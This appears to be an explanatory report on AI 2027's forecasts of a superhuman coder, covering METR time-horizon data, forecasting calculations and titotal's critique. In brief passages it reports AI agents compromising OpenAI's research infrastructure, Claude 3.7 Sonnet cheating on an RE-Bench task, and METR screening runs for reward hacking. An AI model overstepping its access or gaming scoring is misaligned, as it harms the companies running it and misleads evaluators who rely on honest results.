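FutureSearch doubted that companies would follow these incentives. When *AI 2027* came out, FutureSearch objected that the scenario requires at least one leading company to devote most of its resources to building AI for internal use, while OpenAI talked more about consumer revenue.

In October 2025, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* reviewed the evidence company by company. It found that only Anthropic was focusing heavily on coding agents to speed up its own research, and that its staff used Claude Code extensively. OpenAI had built Codex but had shifted strongly towards consumer products, including shopping features and Sora, an app for AI-generated video. Google DeepMind still emphasised fundamental research and invested heavily in its developers' productivity. FutureSearch considered xAI preoccupied with AI companions and X's recommendation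 algorithm, and Meta with AI companions and advertising.

It counted this as weak evidence for a slower takeoff. If Anthropic was the only company on the path described in *AI 2027*, its safety policies might lead it to slow down. Google might be too large and heavily regulated to move as fast as the company in the scenario.

By the spring of 2026 the assessment of OpenAI was out of date. In March Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff that OpenAI must not be "distracted by side quests", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz. Tech Brew (2026) listed some projects she might have meant, including Sora, a web browser called Atlas, shopping tools and a health service. OpenAI then began closing Sora and Atlas and moved resources to Codex, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. OpenAI's business revenue overtook its consumer revenue in July.

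Google also set up a team to improve the programming skills of its Gemini models, partly because its researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, wrote in a memo that Google must "turn our models into primary developers", and required every Gemini engineer to use internal agents for complex tasks. The Decoder reports that he told employees better coding was a step towards AI that can improve itself.

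FutureSearch found that only Anthropic was focusing on building agents to speed up its research, but in 2026 at least OpenAI and Google were doing so too. There is much less evidence about Meta. The company tracks how much AI its employees use, but heavy use doesn't show that it is building such agents.

OpenAI's change of direction is limited evidence because selling coding tools to businesses is also a commercial priority. A company could abandon consumer products and still use most of its computing power to serve customers. Brin's memo and OpenAI's internal spending are stronger evidence because they concern the companies' own development work. But heavy internal use is still well short of FutureSearch's original condition, which was that a company devote most of its resources to internal use.

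The argument about Anthropic's caution has also weakened. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow development alone and would want the whole industry to slow down. Safety problems did briefly slow OpenAI. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, though it continued other research.

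FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) still described commercial distractions as very real, but now questioned whether they would slow development much. Its author, Schwarz, moved his forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. That is a small change, given that two of the companies FutureSearch had expected to be distracted were now competing over coding agents.

### Can coding run far ahead of general ability?

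AI has improved at coding early and fast. The test scores and sales are evidence of this, and agents now write most of the code at some leading companies (more than 90% at Anthropic). But the coding milestones require AI to do all of the coding, and nobody has shown that AI will do that before it can do most other skilled work.

Coding's lead may also be smaller than it appears, because researchers measure coding more than most other work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that existing tests of AI's research ability mainly cover software engineering and rarely cover choosing or ranking ideas. Clear progress will be visible sooner in a field with many good tests than in one with few, even if AI is improving equally fast at both.

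Still, there are signs that automation is further along in coding than in other work. Developers have let coding agents decide what to do next, while in most other practical uses they have specified the steps in advance to make the results more reliable, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, a 2026 newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

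The parts of a programmer's job besides typing code would stop programming from being automated even further ahead of other work. Schwarz gives the example of making a kernel, a small, heavily used piece of code, run faster. Even after a human scientist has chosen that project, someone has to decide which approach to try first, divide the work among the agents and fit the results together. He thought such difficulties, especially communication between agents, were the most likely source of unexpected delay. FutureSearch allowed 14.7 months for unforeseen problems, while the AI Futures forecasters allowed 4.3.

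Planning and communication are also general skills. If an AI needs them to finish the last part of a programmer's job, it will probably be good at management and many other office jobs by then. The automated coder and something close to general intelligence would then arrive at about the same time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy seems to hold a similar view. In October 2025 he argued that useful agents were about a decade away because it would take that long to make them actually work.

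Alternatively, AI companies could avoid the need for these skills instead of waiting for AI to learn them. They could reorganise the work so that agents need to communicate less, or train agents specifically to plan software projects, which is narrower than learning to plan in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. They also acknowledge there is no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

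People still do most of the planning. Pistillo and colleagues find that AI companies have delegated less of their decision-making than of any other part of research, and that people still approve the most consequential steps. This fits the idea that AI lacks judgement, but even if AI could make these decisions well, companies might keep them because mistakes could have serious consequences. A superhuman coder wouldn't need to set research direction, so the smaller decisions within a project are a better test of whether AI has the judgement to be one. Agents have been making more of those decisions.

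Progress in coding could also spread quickly to other work, which would shorten coding's lead. Anthropic has suggested that what happens on Claude Code may preview the future of knowledge work. In January 2026, 11 months after the first version of Claude Code, it released an early version of Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates applications for office workers without showing them the underlying code. Rijo reports that, in its prospectus, the company says Cowork's adoption "outpaced" Claude Code's at the same stage.

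Cowork's fast adoption doesn't prove that it is as good at office work as Claude Code is at programming, and its users had already seen what coding agents could do. But AI may automate much of office work before it can do all of programming. For example, it could be doing most of an accountant's job before it can do the hardest tenth of a programmer's.

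## Time horizon: measuring AI by the length of tasks it completes

Most tests of coding agents produce a percentage score, which gives little idea of how hard the tasks were and stops being useful once every good model scores close to 100%. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret, because an AI with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

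### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.
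3. The AI, which has tools for running code, attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. METR finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. That length is the AI's time horizon.

Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve:

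ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success, p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and t is the time a person needs. A higher α means a more capable AI. A larger β means the AI's chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR originally estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points are enough to work out the whole curve of success rate against task length. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.76.

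| Time a skilled person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 34 minutes | 3.1 to 1 | 76% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 1.76 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 0.57 to 1 | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 0.32 to 1 | 24% |

GPT-5's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so raising its reliability from 50% to 80% requires tasks less than a fifth as long. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

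A 50% success rate can include tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What a 20-hour horizon does not mean

An AI's 20-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task. The AI itself may take less time, because agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

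The AI also may not be able to do 20 hours of other kinds of mental work. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

A typical long task in METR's sense is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A set of short tasks does not count as one long task. An AI that solves 1,000 one-hour maths problems has done a one-hour task 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could have solved one each.

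METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer or recent hire would be. Someone who works on the same code every day might finish much sooner, so an AI with a 20-hour horizon may be unable to do 20 hours of an experienced employee's work. The horizon also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up people's work, which METR studies in separate trials.

### From one hour to 27 hours

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best public model had a time horizon of about an hour. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

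METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a revised task set. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

The revision changed some estimates considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The trend became steeper because older models' horizons were now lower and newer models' were higher. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (with a confidence interval of 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. METR had also changed its testing software, but it ran models on both systems and found that the software change explained only a small part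 of the difference.

The table shows estimates from the revised tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
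| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Opus 4.6 could do so many of the tasks that METR had few left to show where its limit was. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

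*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. Twenty-seven hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days, though *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as about a working week.

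Because the tasks changed, the 12-hour and 27-hour figures aren't directly comparable. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Some readers of the forum post *METR Time Horizons* doubted the size of the jump in early 2026. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon had attracted a lot of attention, but one commenter pointed out that its 80% horizon was roughly on the line through earlier models. Another suggested that measurement noise had inflated recent 50% estimates, and a third replied that some METR staff thought so too. METR thinks the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

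### Work that is hard to check

All of these horizons were measured on tasks that a computer can score, and AI does worse when good work is harder to recognise. METR saw this in early 2026, when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. In one set of tests, MirrorCode, they rebuilt complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

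Kinniment and colleagues' November tests showed a similar contrast. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations for use in its own research, and its staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse than people on another task, grading philosophical arguments.

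Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful, while Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use. Faisal's wording fits better with METR's grade of "borderline above the bar" for the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar".

That is real progress, but a few verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The results also matter more for the superhuman AI researcher milestone than for the superhuman coder milestone.

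### Few long tasks and uncertain timings

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and relied on estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole set had no valid human timing, for example because too few people succeeded. The problem is hard to avoid because timing four people on a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates.

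ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much the uncertainty in these times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less reliable, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time is more reliable because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. An error of 2.3 times equals about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November rate.

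Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one such error, which is that METR's strongest contractors may have worked on the hardest tasks. If they did, an ordinary professional would need longer for those tasks than METR's times, and AI's horizon has been growing faster than the published trend.

METR's timings also have biases in opposite directions. METR counts only successful attempts, which probably leaves out many of the people who would have taken longest. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project.

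Even with perfect timings, the time a task takes humans would not be an exact guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks, without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

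GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so some of the growth after it probably reflects smaller gains in ability than the chart suggests. This does little to undermine the more recent trend, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length above 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But there could be another range, among tasks that take several days, where difficulty barely rises with length, and they analysed too few of those tasks to tell.

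### Clean tasks and real jobs

METR accepts that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, since they are self-contained and have precise instructions and a clear standard for success. In its original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR has also estimated time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed greatly in length. If messy work follows the same pattern, AI's time horizon on it will be shorter than METR's chart shows but will grow at a similar rate.

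Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI is improving much more slowly on real work than METR's chart shows. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal's summary, he put the time horizon on real work at 80% success at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and the gap had roughly tripled since June.

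Naam estimated the time horizons in his ratios from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rather than using horizons METR measured for those models. The ratios therefore depend on how well that conversion works. Employees also choose which tasks to give agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. Some of the tasks may also be impossible.

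Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on the company's own work. METR's figure for the best public models was 27 hours. Part of the difference may come from OpenAI's staff knowing their own systems, so that a task that takes them two hours would take a newcomer longer, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

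Epoch AI also tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The horizon that would replace a programmer

No one has established what time horizon an AI would need to replace a programmer. METR warns that even an AI with an eight-hour horizon, a full working day, couldn't automate every job. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing work that a program can't score.

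Kokotajlo's possible thresholds for the coding milestone ranged from one month to a hundred years. In working time, going from 27 hours to one month takes fewer than three doublings, while reaching a hundred years takes almost thirteen. Forecasters who agree on METR's measurements could therefore still disagree by years about when AI will automate coding.

Guesses about what AI could do with shorter horizons are uncertain too. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that models would need a horizon of about six months to double the speed of research at AI companies. By November 2026, the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours, and METR's study of Anthropic suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress there.

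## How AI 2027 turned measurements into a date for the superhuman coder

*AI 2027* had to choose a threshold anyway. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published two ways of estimating when a company would have a superhuman coder. The simpler one, time horizon extension, extends METR's trend to the horizon they thought such an AI would need. The other, benchmarks and gaps, estimates when AI will match the best people on a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for the parts of the job those tasks leave out. FutureSearch supplied its own numbers for benchmarks and gaps.

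The year in the scenario's title was roughly Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, Eli Lifland told Filan (2026) in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP. He said the timeline forecasts came later, when moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting, and were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning". Both methods did make 2027 one of the most likely years. But the forecasters chose most of the inputs themselves and already had a date in mind, so this agreement is fairly weak evidence for 2027.

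### Time horizon extension

The starting point and the trend came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated everything else. The table gives their central values, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
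| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 work-years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 work-months (16 hours to 2 work-years) |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings get shorter / stay the same / get longer | 45% / 45% / 10% | 40% / 50% / 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

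The 15 minutes is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon. A work-year is 2,000 hours and a work-month is 160, so Lifland's threshold of 10 work-years is 20,000 hours and Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 work-months is 240 hours.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle projects that take a company's best engineers about six months. He raised the figure to ten years on METR's scale to allow for METR's tidy tasks and its reliance on people new to the code. When METR had outsiders fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff. Jurkovic, by contrast, argued that an AI that reached a month on the same scale might already be better than people at a lot of coding, because the people METR tested had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes.

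AI 2027's doubling time was a compromise between differing estimates. METR's data gave seven months for 2019 to 2025 but three and a half months from 2024 onward, and SWE-bench scores implied two and a half. A forecaster relying on the longest record would have used seven months, and that record has held up. After METR (2026) revised its tasks, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, provided the old estimates were used for the earliest models.

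The forecasters also had to decide whether the doubling time would change. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential. They thought this fairly likely because, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Anyone who can manage a month of work already knows how to plan it and recover from mistakes. In the superexponential case, they assumed each doubling would take 10% less time than the last.

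### From 15 minutes to ten work-years

Lifland's central values require this many doublings:

log₂(20,000 hours / 0.25 hours) = log₂ 80,000 ≈ 16.3

At a steady 4.5 months each, 16.3 doublings take 73 months. Counting from April 2025, AI would reach the threshold in May 2031.

If each doubling is 10% shorter, the first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next 3.65, and the sixteenth takes less than one. To add them up, let t be the length of the first doubling, r the ratio between one doubling and the next (here 0.9), and n the number of doublings. The total time T is

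T = t + tr + tr² + … + trⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by r and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except the first and the last:

T(1 − r) = t(1 − rⁿ), so T = t(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With Lifland's values this gives 45 × (1 − 0.9¹⁶·³), or about 37 months. The threshold moves from May 2031 to May 2028.

Under the formula, T can never exceed t / (1 − r), because rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows. When r is 0.9, that limit is ten times the length of the first doubling, or 45 months. AI therefore reaches a horizon of ten work-years after 37 months, a million work-years after 44 months, and every finite horizon by January 2029, after which the formula gives no meaningful result.

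The threshold therefore matters much less on this curve than on a steady trend. Lifland's threshold is more than 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but AI reaches it only eight months later, compared with 29 months if the doubling time stays constant. The 10% reduction in each doubling time matters more. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, Lifland's 37 months would become 51, and if each were 15% shorter, they would become 28. The April 2025 version used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, so it didn't account for uncertainty about that figure.

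The adjustments for cost and speed and for unreleased models together add about three months, which gives August 2031 on the steady trend and August 2028 on the superexponential one.

Lifland's median was August 2027, earlier than both. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that AI would speed up its own development along the way. The forecasters expressed this speedup as a progress multiplier, meaning how many times faster progress runs with AI help than with humans alone. Their multiplier applied only to software, which they assumed accounted for half of all AI progress, with computing power accounting for the other half. Lifland's multiplier began at about 1.1 and reached 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived, while Jurkovic's ended at 5.5. With Lifland's numbers, the speedup cuts the wait almost in half.

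To get a range of dates, the forecasters ran the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their intervals. In Lifland's forecast, the single most likely year for the superhuman coder to arrive was 2026.

### The same calculation from late 2026

METR's November 2026 results were a 27-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The table repeats the calculation starting from these newer figures, without the adjustments for cost, internal models and faster research.

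| Time horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (160 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (summer 2027) | 9 months (summer 2027) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 17 months (spring 2028) |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months (autumn 2029) | 23 months (autumn 2028) |

On the steady trend, setting the threshold at ten work-years instead of one work-month delays the superhuman coder by about two years. Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold was much wider, from one month to 1,200 years of work, and the trend takes 50 months to get from one end to the other. So even a forecaster who knew the trend exactly would be unsure of the date by about four years.

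These dates are also somewhat early, because 27 hours is a 50% horizon and the forecasters' thresholds assume 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that in METR's original results the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. At that ratio, the 80% horizon would be 5.4 hours, which is 2.3 doublings shorter. Starting from 5.4 hours adds about eight months to every date in the steady column and three to six months to those in the other. METR has also changed its tasks, and nobody has checked whether a threshold chosen for the 2025 tasks suits the new ones.

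### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps method because it estimates each part of the difference between test tasks and real work separately, whereas time horizon extension accounts for the whole difference with one adjustment to the threshold.

AI 2027 starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research-engineering tasks from METR, such as writing training scripts and making code run faster. Each task has a continuous score, where 1 matches a reference solution. The median score was 0.12 for people who worked for two hours and 0.66 for those who worked for eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. AI 2027 used only five of the seven tasks. It left out one because models could succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

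AI 2027 counted RE-Bench as saturated once an AI averaged 1.5 at no more than human cost. It took that score to be about what the best person could reach in eight hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters then set their own ranges for the saturation date. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

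An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still need a lot of supervision at a real company. The forecasters listed what it would be missing and arranged the list so that each step includes everything before it:

1. It can do month-long software projects 80% of the time, given clear instructions and tests.
2. It can do them in codebases of more than 500,000 lines.
3. It can work from a vague description, without tests.
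4. It can handle several projects that depend on one another.
5. It can do the specialised work of a leading AI company.
6. It can do all this fast and cheaply enough to count as a superhuman coder.

AI 2027 adds a seventh gap for anything the other six miss. The next table gives each gap's median size, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
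| Month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknowns | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a guide, because the median of a total is usually higher than the total of the medians when the estimates are right-skewed. To convert them to calendar time, the simulation shortened them as AI sped up research, then lengthened them after 2028 on the assumption that computing power and the number of researchers would grow more slowly.

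### Why FutureSearch's date was later

FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, even though FutureSearch expected AI to reach month-long projects sooner. It allowed 12 more months than Lifland for missing feedback, nine more for unknowns, eight more for complex codebases and about seven more for cost and speed.

One piece of FutureSearch's evidence about feedback came from RE-Bench, where AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour and human experts checked 3.4 times. Much of the agents' success came from repeatedly adjusting a solution and checking the score, which is impossible without a score.

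Schwarz and Lifland disagreed about how quickly the cost of running AI would fall. Schwarz said FutureSearch expected the price of running a given level of AI to fall about tenfold a year. Lifland started from Epoch AI's estimate of fiftyfold a year and also expected AI to need less computation for each task. A thirtyfold reduction takes about 18 months at FutureSearch's rate and ten at Epoch AI's. Lifland later found that he had wrongly treated speed and cost as interchangeable, since making every agent 30 times faster is worth more than running 30 times as many. Correcting this mistake would have raised the estimate from 6.9 months to about 8 or 23 months, depending on the data.

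Lifland's and Jurkovic's totals were much closer to each other, differing by ten months. About half of that difference comes from missing feedback and unknowns. Jurkovic also expected AI to saturate RE-Bench sooner.

These estimates are mostly guesses with little data behind them. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that making up for the loss of repeated attempts would take 1 to 18 months of progress. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because that loss is only part of the problem, then by 10% to 50% because the earlier steps would have solved most of the problem. He asked the AI model o3-mini to combine the three ranges and used its answer, 0.8 to 45 months. Splitting the problem up does still show where forecasters disagree.

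The published medians were as follows, again with 80% intervals.

| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

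The last row includes possibilities that the models leave out, such as geopolitical or economic trouble. Including them made all three forecasts later.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of both methods and their code. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland and his colleagues published a full reply that December, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They acknowledged several specific errors but rejected most of the broader criticism.

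titotal objected that the superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon on the same date whether AI starts from 15 minutes or a few nanoseconds, because the limit t / (1 − r) doesn't include the starting horizon. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. He argued that the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so an AI with a tiny horizon would be much further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer.

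That resolves the problem with the nanoseconds, but a practical problem remains. The current doubling time and the 10% together fix the latest possible date, and the forecasters had measurements only for the doubling time.

The AI 2027 team agreed that its original case for expecting shorter doublings was underdeveloped. It also withdrew one argument, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal had pointed out that shorter delays make public progress look faster than it is, so the argument supported the opposite conclusion.

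Their main remaining argument is that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon by definition. Doubling at a steady rate never reaches infinity, so the doubling time must shrink at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. titotal thought it unreasonable to expect infinite horizons, because a person given an unimaginably long time could accomplish a great deal. Others object that some tasks will always be too hard for any AI. Lifland replied that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how hard the tasks are in themselves, and that an AI only has to match people on tasks people can do.

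Lifland is probably right about the definition, but the argument doesn't establish when doublings start to get shorter. They could stay the same length until after AI has automated coding. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, because a four-month project requires much more planning and correction than a one-month project. The 27-hour horizon of November 2026 is below that range.

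Recent data doesn't settle whether growth is superexponential either. titotal suggested that the faster growth since 2024 was a temporary blip or a new, faster exponential trend, and AI 2027's forecasters agreed that it was weak evidence for superexponential growth. METR's later estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time makes a blip unlikely, but it fits a faster exponential trend as well as a superexponential one. The forecasters nevertheless concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

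titotal also ran the model backwards to check its speed-up formula against the past. For dates a few years earlier, the model gave a software progress multiplier below 1. Because the multiplier compares progress with AI to progress without it, this implied that AI had been slowing research down, which made no sense.

The cause was an error in the code. Lifland had meant the benefit from AI, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow by a constant percentage for each unit of progress. The code instead applied the constant percentage to the whole multiplier. If x is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, the two versions are:

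as coded: multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)ˣ

as intended: multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)ˣ

Both formulas start at a speedup of 1.1 and end at 8.5. Halfway there, the coded formula gives 3.06 and the intended one 1.87, so the simulation had AI speeding up research far too early. If a superhuman coder needs 60 months of progress at the 2024 rate, which was roughly the model's median, it arrives in about 31 months under the coded formula and about 39 under the intended one. In the full simulation, the authors found that fixing the error moved the median about nine months later.

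The corrected model also fits past time horizons better when growth is superexponential, though the authors say this was partly luck because they hadn't tested the fit before publishing. The exponential version fits the earliest AI models worse than before.

*AI 2027* included a chart with a smooth curve of rising time horizons, and the team later added new models to it as modest evidence for their forecast. titotal discovered that the curve didn't come from the forecasting model. Lifland had drawn it separately, with each doubling meant to be 15% shorter than the last, instead of 10%, and had run out of time to replace it. The team apologised, then found that another bug had given the curve the wrong shape. They pointed out that the curve predicted longer horizons for 2025 than the model's typical run did, so the new results would have looked more favourable next to the real forecast. Even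 if that is true, readers had no way to check the published model against the chart.

The simulation used the forecasters' own ranges for when RE-Bench would saturate, not the curve fitted to its scores. The original write-up listed those ranges, but titotal thought it gave the impression that the curve had produced them. titotal also questioned the curve's ceiling of about 2, which the forecasters had estimated instead of deriving from the scores. The forecasters defended using judgement for both the ranges and the ceiling. But they basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, blamed time pressure, and left it out of their next model. They also conceded that Lifland's three-month estimate for complex codebases might be inconsistent with superexponential growth, because by then the time horizon would be doubling much faster than he had assumed.

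titotal fitted two curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the past almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. If so few data points can't distinguish between two simple curves, they can't support a model with many more inputs. AI 2027's authors liked this demonstration but thought that leaving out important factors would only force forecasters to adjust for them by instinct afterwards.

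This is partly a disagreement about what such a model is for. titotal didn't want people to base major decisions on it and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that many decisions depend on a forecast whether or not anyone writes it down. Someone choosing law school, which takes years to pay off, is already assuming that AI won't transform the profession first. He would rather use a flawed model, adjusted by judgement, than judgement alone. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer to the original forecast that it relies heavily on intuition.

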